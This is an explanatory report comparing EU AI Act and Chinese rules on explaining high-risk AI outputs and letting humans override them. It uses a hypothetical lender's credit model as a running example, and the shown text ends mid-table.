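# Explanation and Human Override Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems in the European Union and China

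## What explanation and human override mean in these rules

The European Union and China both regulate AI systems that help decide serious matters, such as who gets a loan or a job interview, or which patient a doctor sees first. Both sets of rules require that people be able to understand such a system's output and to overrule or stop the system. In the EU, both duties are in the AI Act, a 2024 regulation. Its oversight provision applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. China has no single equivalent, but its authorities have placed similar duties in several instruments, including trial measures for the ethics review of AI that ten government departments issued in April 2026.

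Most of these terms come from the AI Act. A *high-risk AI system* is either a safety component of a regulated product or a system used for a purpose on a statutory list, such as credit scoring or hiring. The *provider* builds the system or commissions someone else to build it, and then sells it or starts using it under its own name. The *deployer*, such as a bank or an employer, uses the system in its own work and assigns an *overseer*, who monitors it, interprets its output and intervenes. The *affected person* is the person the decision is about. To *override* an output is to replace it with a human decision.

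This report illustrates these terms with a hypothetical lender, whose figures stay the same throughout. The lender's model scores 1,000 loan applications a day and recommends refusing 300. Of those 300 applicants, 270 should be refused and 30 should be approved. A loan officer is responsible for overseeing the recommendations but cannot tell from the recommendations alone which 30 are wrong.

### Why lawmakers pair the two duties

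Suppose the loan officer may overturn any refusal but sees only the word "refuse". If the officer overturns 30 refusals at random, about 3 of those reversals will correct a mistake, and the other 27 will give loans to people whom the model had rightly turned down. If the officer instead has a perfect explanation of every score and knows which 30 refusals are wrong, but the letters go out automatically, all 30 people will still be refused.

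*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and derives four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, and "epistemic access", meaning enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and an action that would avert it. The overseer also needs fitting intentions and self-control, which overseers can lose if the job is too dull for anyone to stay attentive. Overseers lack causal power if they can only watch, if their stop button is broken, or if the organisation ignores their objections by default. How much power is enough depends on the setting. A factory robot might need a stop button, while the ability to overwrite or disregard the output might be enough for a tool that assesses university applications, which is closer to the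 lender's case.

The AI Act puts explanation and human override in one list. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply a high-risk system so that overseers can correctly interpret its output, decide to disregard, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. The Act's preamble links the two in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, which states that overseers need information to decide "if, when and how to intervene". China's ethics review measures also pair them. In the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, a review committee examines whether users can control and intervene in a system's basic operation. The committee also examines, in the next item, whether the applicant reasonably discloses the system's logic and risks and uses effective technical means to make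 it more explainable.

In *Reining in AI Power* (2026), published in the Chinese state-run weekly Beijing Review, Cao Jianfeng focuses more on the affected person. Cao argues that people who do not know why an algorithm treated them as it did can hardly trust it or seek redress, and that explanations should be clearer for weightier decisions, such as those about lending.

A person with both knowledge and power may still do no better than the system alone. Sterz and colleagues report mixed evidence. Some operators catch errors, while others rely too much on a system's output (*automation bias*) or trust it too little and overrule accurate outputs. Organisations also often buy such systems to get past the imperfections of the same people who then have to supervise them. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe the worst outcome as an illusion of control, in which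 people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it. The argument for pairing the duties therefore concerns only the minimum that oversight needs.

### Who needs the explanation

Explanations have at least three audiences, and a text that serves one of them may be useless to another. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, notes that explainability has no agreed definition. US regulatory agencies define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. The OECD defines it as enabling affected people to understand how the system arrived at an outcome.

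The overseer has to act on a case, usually before the decision takes effect. At the lender, the officer has to find 30 mistakes among 300 refusals, and so needs to know what drove a particular score and where the model tends to go wrong, such as on thin credit files or income from abroad. The affected person, here a refused applicant, has only one case and wants to know the main reasons for the refusal, whether they rest on an error, and perhaps what would lead to a different answer next time. The regulator has to judge the system as a whole, including how it treats the day's 999 other applications.

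In the AI Act these audiences correspond to separate duties. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, distinguish three layers: technical documentation that the provider prepares in advance, instructions and oversight measures for the deployer, and "clear and meaningful explanations" for affected persons. They conclude that the technical documentation must be detailed and complete, that explanations for overseers need reasonable coverage but not brevity, and that explanations for affected persons must be short and need not cover the model's full rationale. One of the three researchers, a lawyer, did the legal coding, and no court has confirmed it. The pattern is still plausible, and it agrees with guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, under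 which auditors and supervisors require more comprehensive technical information than policyholders.

Regulators also differ from the other two audiences in what they are allowed to see. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, separates technical opacity, where a model is too complex for people to follow, from legal opacity, where its owner keeps it secret. Even a simple decision tree can be a black box to outsiders if the company treats it as a trade secret. Söderlund argues that the AI Act largely deals with legal opacity by giving oversight bodies access under a duty of confidentiality. This access doesn't directly help the refused applicant, and it doesn't reduce technical opacity, because an inspector with full access to a deep neural network may still not understand it.

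### Kinds of explanation

The most direct remedy for technical opacity is an *interpretable model*, one simple enough that its own rules or weights can serve as the reason for its output. An example is a scorecard that adds points for steady income and subtracts points for missed payments. With more complex models, developers usually turn to a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces after the model has run. Unlike the scorecard's rules, this explanation may differ from what the model computed. The match between the two is called *faithfulness*. A faithful explanation names the inputs that influenced the output and leaves out those that did not. Sovrano and colleagues add that an explanation is also faithful when it correctly shows that a model discriminates against a group.

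Explanations also differ in whether they describe a single decision or the whole model, and one kind cannot safely be inferred from the other. Income may matter most across the lender's 1,000 applications but have little to do with one particular refusal. Some post-hoc methods work at only one of these levels. A partial dependence plot, for instance, shows how the model's average prediction changes as one input changes. This is useful in technical documentation but cannot by itself justify an individual refusal.

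Two types of post-hoc explanation are common in discussions of lending. The model can be written as a function *f* that turns an applicant's data *x* into a score *f*(*x*), and the lender approves the loan if the score reaches a threshold *t*. A *feature attribution* assigns each input, such as income or age, a share of the score. A *counterfactual explanation* gives data *x*′ close to *x* for which *f*(*x*′) ≥ *t*, showing what would have had to differ for the applicant to get the loan.

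Counterfactual explanations sound like advice, and readers go wrong when they treat them that way. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old loan applicant with a yearly income of $50,000 and $4,000 in a current account. The bank refuses the loan and suggests raising the balance to $14,000. The applicant reasons that with an income of $55,000 they could save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. This plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would work as well as exactly $14,000, and that the answer would stay the same as age and income change. Neither assumption follows from the explanation, and for a complex model both can be false even when the counterfactual is formally correct. The applicant cannot tell from the explanation alone what sort of model the bank uses.

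### Taking part in decisions and supervising a system

The terms for human override are also ambiguous, since engineers and lawyers mean various things by a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose distinguishing the two by cause and effect. A person's involvement is *constitutive*, like a gate, if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. It is *corrective*, like a switch, if the process reaches a decision by default and the person can prevent, change or override it.

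To tell whether the lender's loan officer takes part in decisions or supervises them, it is enough to ask what happens on a day when the officer is absent. If every refusal needs the officer's signature, no refusals go out, and this counts as taking part in the decision, however routine signing has become. If refusals go out each evening unless the officer objects, all 300 go out, including the 30 mistaken ones, and this counts as supervision, however short the period for objections. The officer's screen and training may be identical in both arrangements.

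Taking part does not guarantee attention, though. An officer who has 300 refusals to sign in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, and may well end up signing them all. That officer is a necessary part of the process but does not oversee it. For Baum and Laux, an overseer is someone systematically prepared for the role and in a position to monitor consciously and intervene to reduce risks substantially. This person may leave correct outputs alone most of the time, but the work still has value if they would have stopped a bad one.

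Baum and Laux use the distinction to compare two European provisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", and the natural reading is that a human must take part. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can *effectively* oversee the system. Well-run supervision under the AI Act could therefore protect applicants better than a perfunctory signature that satisfies the wording of the GDPR. This comparison of what the two texts require seems right, but Article 14 also requires human participation in some cases. For certain biometric identification systems, it forbids deployers to act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Baum and Laux do say that they are not trying to interpret the Act's own terms.

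Supervision also varies in timing. The officer can review refusals before they take effect, review them afterwards, or set limits in advance on what the system may decide. Only the first lets the officer change a particular refusal before it reaches the applicant. A monthly review may lead the lender to retrain the model, which helps later applicants. Limits set in advance matter most where a system acts too fast for anyone to follow.

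The person who signs the decisions is often also the only plausible person to supervise the system, which reduces their critical distance. One response is to divide oversight among several people. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many outputs, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. If most of the 30 wrongly refused applicants were self-employed, an analyst with a month of data might notice the pattern sooner than an officer reviewing one file.

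### How the two legal orders are built

In the EU, most of these duties come from the AI Act, a regulation that binds providers and deployers directly in every member state. Its recitals, the numbered paragraphs of the preamble, guide interpretation but are not binding. The Act's requirements are broad, so European standards bodies write technical standards that set out the details. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, it becomes a *harmonised standard*, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also applies to personal data, whether or not AI is involved. It limits solely automated decisions and gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind them, although trade secrets can restrict that right, as Söderlund notes. In the *SCHUFA* case, which Baum and Laux cite, the EU's Court of Justice held that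 producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, so the GDPR reaches further into lending than its wording might suggest.

China has no comprehensive AI law. The national legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. General statutes rank highest, chiefly the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Under them, government departments issue measures for particular technologies and uses. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey from the law firm Han Kun by 解, 任 and 周 (2026), traces these measures from recommendation algorithms in 2022 to services that imitate human personalities in 2026. The ethics review measures belong to this layer. Policy opinions have less force and mainly set a direction. For example,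 three departments issued implementation opinions on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with considerable autonomy, on 8 May 2026, as reported in Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China, which led the work, presents them in its *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) as a way of carrying out the State Council's "AI+" policy. Technical standards are either mandatory (GB) or recommended (GB/T). A company may lawfully depart from a recommended standard, but regulators widely refer to these standards when assessing legal compliance.

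## Finding out which rules apply to a system, and from when

In the EU, a company can usually tell whether an AI system is high-risk by applying one test, based mainly on the system's purpose. In China, it has to check several instruments one by one. They apply under different conditions, and some are much more binding than others.

### Where the EU test starts

The most detailed guide to the test is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026. The Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) gives 23 July 2026 as the end of the consultation, and a newsletter, EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk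 guidelines* (2026), gives the end of 2026 as the target for the final text. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists the guidelines as a draft on a page that already carries the new application dates. Until the final text appears, companies are classifying their systems using an interpretation that may change.

The software must first meet the Act's definition of an AI system, which covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Some automated decision-making therefore falls outside the Act. One example might be software that applies a table of points that bank staff wrote by hand.

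The provider then looks at the system's *intended purpose*, which is the use the provider itself describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The European Commission closes off the easiest ways for providers to choose their own classification through these descriptions. A line in the terms of service that excludes high-risk uses does not help a provider whose marketing promotes them. If a provider presents a general tool as suitable for almost anything, without consistent limits, the tool's intended purpose includes high-risk uses too. A customer, such as a bank, that adapts a general tool to a high-risk purpose may also take on the duties of a provider.

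### Regulated products

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU safety laws for products such as lifts, toys, medical devices and radio equipment. An AI system is high-risk under this route if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and if that law also requires a third party to assess the product's conformity. Some of these laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. The European Commission interprets the Act to mean that a system remains high-risk even if its manufacturer uses this option. Osborne Clarke considers this a broad interpretation that covers more systems than businesses may have assumed.

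Whether an AI system is a safety component can depend on what its failure could cause. The draft gives the example of an AI system that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. Its purpose is to save energy, but it is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or a fire. A system that plans heating times around a family's habits is not a safety component, because its failure leads only to discomfort or a higher bill.

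The draft quotes a definition of "safety component" that the European Union has since narrowed through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to its preamble, the old wording risked making more systems high-risk than the Act's approach justified, and functions that serve only user assistance, performance optimisation or convenience are not safety functions. The gas example may well still hold, because it depends on the consequences of failure, but manufacturers should check it against the amended text.

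Only a few provisions of the AI Act apply directly to products in Section B of the annex, which include cars and aircraft. The duties on explanation and oversight are meant to apply to these products later, through their own sector laws.

### Listed uses

Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if it has one of the listed uses. The Commission can amend the list only under conditions set in the Act.

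In credit scoring, small differences between systems can determine whether they are covered. The entry covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score. The European Commission reads it as including a credit agency's scoring system even if another company makes the lending decision. It excludes systems that assess only companies, systems whose main purpose is to detect fraud, and systems that only set prices. A system that combines scoring and pricing in one process is covered.

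The type of loan matters as well, because the entry concerns access to essential services. The draft counts ordinary loans and mortgages as essential but leaves out "leisure/travel loans" and premium credit cards. A provider relying on this exclusion has to show the authorities that its system is solely for such products. Many lenders would probably find that hard, since one model often scores several types of loan, and a model with mixed uses is high-risk.

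### The exemption and the profiling rule

Article 6(3) lets the provider of a listed system exempt it if the system does no more than one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for;
- improve the result of finished human work, for instance by flagging contradictions in a written decision;
- detect patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
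- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

A provider whose system meets one condition may treat it as exempt even if some risk remains, because there is no further, general test of whether the system is dangerous. Perhaps for that reason, the European Commission reads the conditions narrowly. A tool that sorts visa documents into fixed folders can qualify, but one that labels them "useful" or "less useful" does not, because it makes a value judgement. A tool that points an official to the relevant legal provisions may be preparatory, while one that recommends an outcome in a particular case is not. Providers also cannot avoid the rules by dividing a system into harmless-looking modules, because the modules count as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone.

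A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even when it meets one of the four conditions. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their economic situation, health or performance at work. The draft gives the example of a tool that compares a company's hiring decisions with its past pattern. The tool could be exempt, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Simply grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve prediction or judgement about them.

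Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies, without asking an authority first. They must document their reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments keep the registration but simplify its contents, according to their preamble. Authorities can demand the written assessment, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and impose penalties if the provider misclassified the system to avoid those rules.

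### Whether a human decision-maker changes the answer

According to the European Commission, a system that would otherwise be high-risk remains so even if a person takes the final decision, because the person's involvement does not change what the system is for. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system flags applications for sickness benefits that might be fraudulent, and a case handler then investigates. The system is still high-risk because the flag determines who faces delay, scrutiny and possibly refusal. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from the classification, so companies cannot avoid the classification by adding an overseer.

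The draft's passages on human involvement, the exemption and credit scoring do not separately cover a person who formally makes the decision but cannot in practice overturn the system's output. By the draft's reasoning, that person's lack of power would not change how a system such as a credit model is classified, but it would be evidence that the system or its user fails the oversight requirements.

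The exemption could still depend partly on whether a person has real power to check the output. In one of the draft's examples, a tool that transcribes and summarises an official's conversation with a benefits applicant is exempt insofar as the official was present and can check the summary. For tools that detect unusual decisions, the draft calls for human review that is "meaningful and comprehensive". Review by someone who could not depart from the tool's findings would probably not meet that standard, although this conclusion does not appear in the draft.

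### The lender under the EU test

If the hypothetical lender's model learned from past loans how to score applicants, it is an AI system. Annex I is irrelevant because the model is not part of a regulated product, but scoring individuals who want ordinary loans is a listed use. The exemption is unavailable because the model goes beyond preparation by recommending refusal in 300 particular cases a day, and because it profiles applicants by using personal data to evaluate their economic situation. The model would be high-risk regardless of how many refusals the loan officer signed.

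If the lender built the model itself and uses it under its own name, it has the duties of both provider and deployer. If it bought the model, most of the design duties fall on the seller.

Systems that score self-employed applicants are harder to classify. The European Commission treats sole traders as natural persons, but one of its examples excludes from the high-risk category a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business using only business data. If the lender moved its self-employed applicants to a separate model based on their business accounts, that model might not be high-risk, even though a refusal would affect the same people. It would help if the final guidelines clarified this.

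The entry also does not cover a chatbot that helps the lender's applicants complete the form, or a tool that manages complaints about refusals, as long as it does not score anyone again. The lender could therefore sort complaints from the 30 people wrongly refused each day using a system subject to far fewer requirements than the one used to refuse them.

### When the EU duties apply

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes credit assessment among the postponed uses, so the rules apply to the lender from 2 December 2027.

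The European Union says it delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards meant to show providers how to comply were late, as were the national arrangements for supervising and assessing systems. Together these had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Commission had proposed linking the new dates to readiness, but the final law set fixed delays instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, but the duties will apply on those dates even if the standards are late again.

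Under Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market or in use before a cut-off date only if their design changes significantly after that date. A private lender that kept an old model largely unchanged could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The European Commission's draft gives the cut-off as 2 August 2026, which was the old application date, so companies should check it against the amended Act.

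The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply to the lender even before then, and since the *SCHUFA* ruling they can cover the credit score itself.

### The Chinese routes

China has no AI law and no official draft of one, so it has no national definition of a high-risk system. Chinese academics have published proposals for such a law, but these have no official status. A system may face strict treatment under data protection law, the ethics review measures, policy on AI agents or the rules of a particular sector, and more than one of these can apply at once.

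#### Automated decisions about individuals

The Personal Information Protection Law has the greatest legal force of these because it is a national statute. It took effect in November 2021. Article 24 requires organisations that use personal information for automated decisions to make those decisions transparent. If a decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation. There is no list of uses that trigger this right. *算法透明层次论* (安晋城, 2023), an article on layers of algorithmic transparency, criticises the provision as too general and abstract, leaving key questions unanswered. A loan refusal would very probably count as a major effect, so the lender has to comply with Article 24 if it operates in China.

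#### Ethics review

The ethics review measures apply to research and development in China that may create ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. They build on general science ethics rules from 2023, as Geopolitechs explains, and organisations carry out most of the reviews themselves. Some projects also need a re-examination by outside experts. China Electronics News, an industry newspaper, lists three kinds:

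- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms and applications able to mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes;
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or personal health.

*China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026) describes the measures as China's first dedicated regulations in this field, whereas Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls them a "guideline". The full Chinese text suggests a status between the two. It is worded as obligations and took effect on issue, but it has the reference number of a joint departmental document, dated 20 March 2026, rather than a ministerial order, which probably places it below formal departmental rules. The measures are also still on trial, and in May 2026 the industry ministry began a pilot programme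 in selected provinces (Xinhua, *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services*, 2026).

Article 26 of the measures makes the expert list narrower in practice. A project may skip the re-examination if it is already subject to registration, filing or approval under the rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI, and if that process covers ethics. As 解 and colleagues describe, providers of recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion already have to file them with the authorities. Many of the opinion-shaping systems on the list may therefore qualify for the exception.

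The lender's model probably does not need expert re-examination because it makes no decisions about health or physical safety, although the Chinese wording of the third category ends with "and so on" (等), which leaves it open. An ordinary ethics review is more plausible if the lender develops the model itself, because reviewers have to consider bias and fairness. If the lender buys a finished model, it may not be doing research or development at all.

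These measures are also the closest Chinese text to the AI Act's combination of explanation and human control, but they do not use the category of high-risk systems. They also contain neither "explainable decision logic" (决策逻辑可解释) nor "intervention interface" (干预接口). Companies should not treat those two phrases as requirements of Chinese law unless their issuer is identified.

#### AI agents and particular sectors

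The agent opinions of May 2026 call for closer control of agents in "sensitive sectors and key industries". As policy opinions, they do not create enforceable duties by themselves. The lender's model only produces scores and recommendations, so it is not an agent. It could become one if the lender let it gather documents, contact applicants and issue decisions by itself.

Sector rules are often more concrete. The banking regulator's 2020 measures on internet loans, which are formal departmental rules, require commercial banks to have a human review process to supplement automatic approval by risk models. If the lender is a commercial bank that lends online, this is the Chinese rule that most directly concerns the loan officer's job. In health care, trial rules from 2022 forbid AI software to replace doctors in online consultations. These rules are an administrative document and have less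 force than the banking measures. The Supreme People's Court issued opinions the same year that allow AI to assist judges but not to decide cases for them. These opinions guide the courts and do not regulate private companies.

The lender therefore has firm duties in both the EU and China, but for different reasons. In the EU, its model is high-risk because credit scoring is a listed use. In China, its main duties come from the effect of its decisions on individuals and, if it is a bank, from banking regulation. Quite different Chinese rules could apply to a hospital or a court, even if it used a similar model.

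### Penalties

Under Article 99 of the AI Act, a provider or deployer that breaches the Act's main duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower figure. Breaches of the GDPR's rules on automated decisions can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher. Under both laws, the percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million, so the percentage sets the maximum fine for a large bank. The lender can already be fined under the GDPR, but not for breaching the AI Act's high-risk duties before December 2027.

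The Chinese ethics review measures set no fines. Article 32 refers violations to other legislation, including the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Science and Technology Progress Law. A company that neglected only the explainability part of its ethics review might therefore be hard to fine, unless its conduct also breached one of those statutes. The agent opinions contain no penalties.

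Under China's Personal Information Protection Law, regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its previous year's turnover for serious violations. The equivalent turnover limits in the EU are 3% for breaches of the AI Act's high-risk duties and 4% for breaches of the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Chinese regulators can also suspend the company's business and fine the managers directly responsible up to 1 million yuan each.

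## Making a system's output interpretable to its users

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that deployers, those who use the systems, can interpret the output. The closest Chinese text is a line in a list of points that ethics reviewers consider. Neither text specifies a method of explanation, so providers have to choose one, and their choice largely determines what a user such as a loan officer sees on the screen.

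### What Article 13 requires

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". It must also be transparent enough for the provider and deployer to meet their other duties under the Act, such as the deployer's duty to assign competent people to oversee the system. If a lender's officer cannot oversee a model with the information supplied, it does not meet this standard.

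The preamble is a little more specific. According to *Recital 72*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, deployers should be able to understand how the system works, evaluate it, and know its strengths and limits. The recital also calls for providers to consider what their target deployers need and can be expected to know. Instructions that suit a large bank's risk department could therefore be too technical for a small credit union.

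Article 13 also requires instructions for use, which must be concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to deployers. They must always cover:

- who the provider is and how to contact it;
- the system's intended purpose;
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that deployers can expect, and known circumstances that could affect them;
- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, in which the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
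- any later changes that the provider had already planned at the first conformity assessment;
- the human oversight measures, including technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs;
- the computing resources, expected lifetime and maintenance that the system needs.

Other items apply only conditionally. The instructions describe the system's performance for particular groups and the specifications for its input data "when appropriate", and explain how to collect and read its logs "where relevant". The two items closest to explanation apply only "where applicable": the system's technical ability to provide information that explains its output, and information that helps deployers interpret that output.

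The general duty to make the output interpretable applies whether or not a system has explanatory functions, so a provider cannot fully avoid it by arguing that its system has none to describe. But a user can interpret an output in some sense without knowing its causes. Suppose the instructions tell the lender's officer that one in ten recommended refusals is wrong, which matches the 30 mistakes among 300. The officer then knows how far to trust a refusal, but not why the model refused this applicant. The wording of Article 13 does not clearly rule out a system that provides only this error rate. Such a system is hard to defend under the oversight provision, though, because an officer who knows only the error rate would again be overturning refusals at random.

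### What the article leaves open

Article 13 does not specify how well a deployer must understand a system's output, and it does not itself require the provider to check that any deployer has understood it. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), an issue paper from a Brussels think tank, argues that much of the difficulty in applying the Act comes from its breadth. The same provisions have to cover many technical approaches and very different uses. A standard of understanding written for credit scores might be meaningless for software that reads X-rays.

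Engineers have begun to work out how providers can meet Article 13. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* matches explainability techniques to the paragraphs of the article they can help with, including the items on explaining outputs and on oversight. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn the Act's main technical requirements into 488 questions for providers of recruitment systems. The questions on Article 13 cover how the provider defines a sufficient degree of transparency, whether it validated that definition with actual recruiters, and how it verifies that an explanation reflects the process behind the output.

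They also ask how recruiters find out that two candidates' scores do not differ significantly. The lender has the same problem near its cutoff. If the margin of error is several points, an applicant just below the cutoff and one just above it are practically indistinguishable, yet only one gets the loan. An officer who sees only the two decisions cannot know that the applicants were so close.

These questions are useful, but the provider still decides what counts as "sufficient", at least until an authority or court disagrees. Punzi and colleagues also leave empirical evaluation of the toolkit to future work.

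### What the draft standard and Spain's regulator add

European standards bodies are drafting a standard on transparency, prEN 18229-2. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as providing terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It applies across sectors, so it probably won't specify how many reasons a credit explanation should list. While it remains a draft, following it gives companies no presumption of compliance.

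The number prEN 18229-2 can mislead because DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project listing from the German standards institute, used it for a part on accuracy and robustness. In March 2026, a Serbian listing, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), still grouped transparency with human oversight in Part 3. By September, Part 3 covered only oversight, as shown in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Companies that rely on an older summary of "Part 2" should check which text it describes. The part on logging is further along and went out for public enquiry on 28 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*.

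*EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (iTeh Standards, 2025), a finished standard, provides a common vocabulary for transparency disclosures. It could help a bank compare two vendors' disclosures, but it does not prescribe steps for making a model understandable.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), gives much more concrete advice in a non-binding guide meant to help companies until harmonised standards arrive. It recommends that providers choose the simplest model that meets their objectives and weigh any gain in accuracy against the loss of transparency. It contrasts "white-box" models, such as linear regression and decision trees, with "black-box" models, such as neural networks and decision forests (combinations of many trees). It warns that providers may have to give up a black-box model in high-risk uses because people cannot understand it well enough.

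The guide applies this advice to two invented systems, one that awards benefits to poor families and one that controls an insulin pump. In both cases AESIA chooses decision trees and linear regression over neural networks, reasoning that the extra accuracy might not matter, but it gives no accuracy figures. A wrong insulin dose can injure someone, so a real provider of the pump would have to show that the extra accuracy does not matter.

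AESIA also wants explanations of the system's overall logic, its treatment of groups of similar cases, and its individual decisions. An official could then check why the system turned down one family and whether it treated comparable families alike. Officials and families should get explanations in plain language, and engineers should get a technical account. Explanations should leave out some information, such as every member's finances in a refusal sent to a family, or details that would help attackers manipulate the system.

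AESIA's guide goes beyond the law in defining transparency as making a system entirely interpretable to everyone who creates it or interacts with it. Article 13 requires only enough transparency for deployers, so a provider that fell short of the Spanish definition would not necessarily breach the Act.

### The Chinese clauses

Under Article 15(4) of China's ethics review measures, as translated by Geopolitechs, reviewers consider whether the applicant reasonably discloses the system's purpose, operational logic, interaction methods and potential risks. They also consider whether the applicant uses "effective technical means" to make the system more explainable.

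This goes further than the AI Act in expressly calling for technical work on explainability. It is otherwise looser, because it does not state who should receive the disclosures or how reviewers should judge whether the technical means are effective, and it requires nothing like instructions for use. In practice, an organisation's own ethics committee sets the threshold case by case, so two companies with similar models could face different demands. Under Article 12, applicants must give the committee a description of the algorithm's mechanisms and principles, the data sources, the testing methods, and the fields and groups for which they intend the system. The committee must include experts in AI technology, ethics and law, and it can require changes before it approves a project.

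The 2022 rules on algorithm recommendation, which four government departments issued jointly, cover internet services that use algorithms to push, rank, filter or generate information for users. Article 16 requires these services to tell users clearly that they use such algorithms and to publish the algorithms' basic principles, purposes and main operating mechanisms. Article 12 only encourages them to make their rules for searching, ranking and pushing content more transparent and explainable. The lender's credit model probably falls outside these rules, but a feature in its app that ranked loan offers for visitors could fall within them. Even then, publishing how the ranking generally works would not explain a particular result.

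For lending, the most relevant Chinese text may be JR/T 0221-2021, a financial-sector standard issued by the People's Bank of China in 2021. It sets out how to evaluate AI algorithms used in finance for security, explainability, accuracy and performance. The standard is recommended, so it does not bind lenders by itself. Lack of transparency remains a concern. In China Daily's *Finance sector AI oversight encouraged* (2026), Sheila Bair, who sits on an international advisory council to China's financial regulator, names it and algorithmic bias as emerging risks, particularly in credit decisions.

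### Interpretable models

Suppose the lender's model is a scorecard with two inputs, and that it learned its weights from past loans:

score = 600 + 2 × (years in current job) − 0.5 × (debt ratio in percent)

The debt ratio is the share of monthly income that goes to debt payments. The lender approves applicants who score at least 580. The table compares the average applicant with one of the day's 300 refused applicants, who has been in their job for one year and has a debt ratio of 60%.

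| | Average applicant | Refused applicant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Years in job | 6 years: +12 | 1 year: +2 | −10 |
| Debt ratio | 30%: −15 | 60%: −30 | −15 |
| **Score** | **597** | **572** | **−25** |

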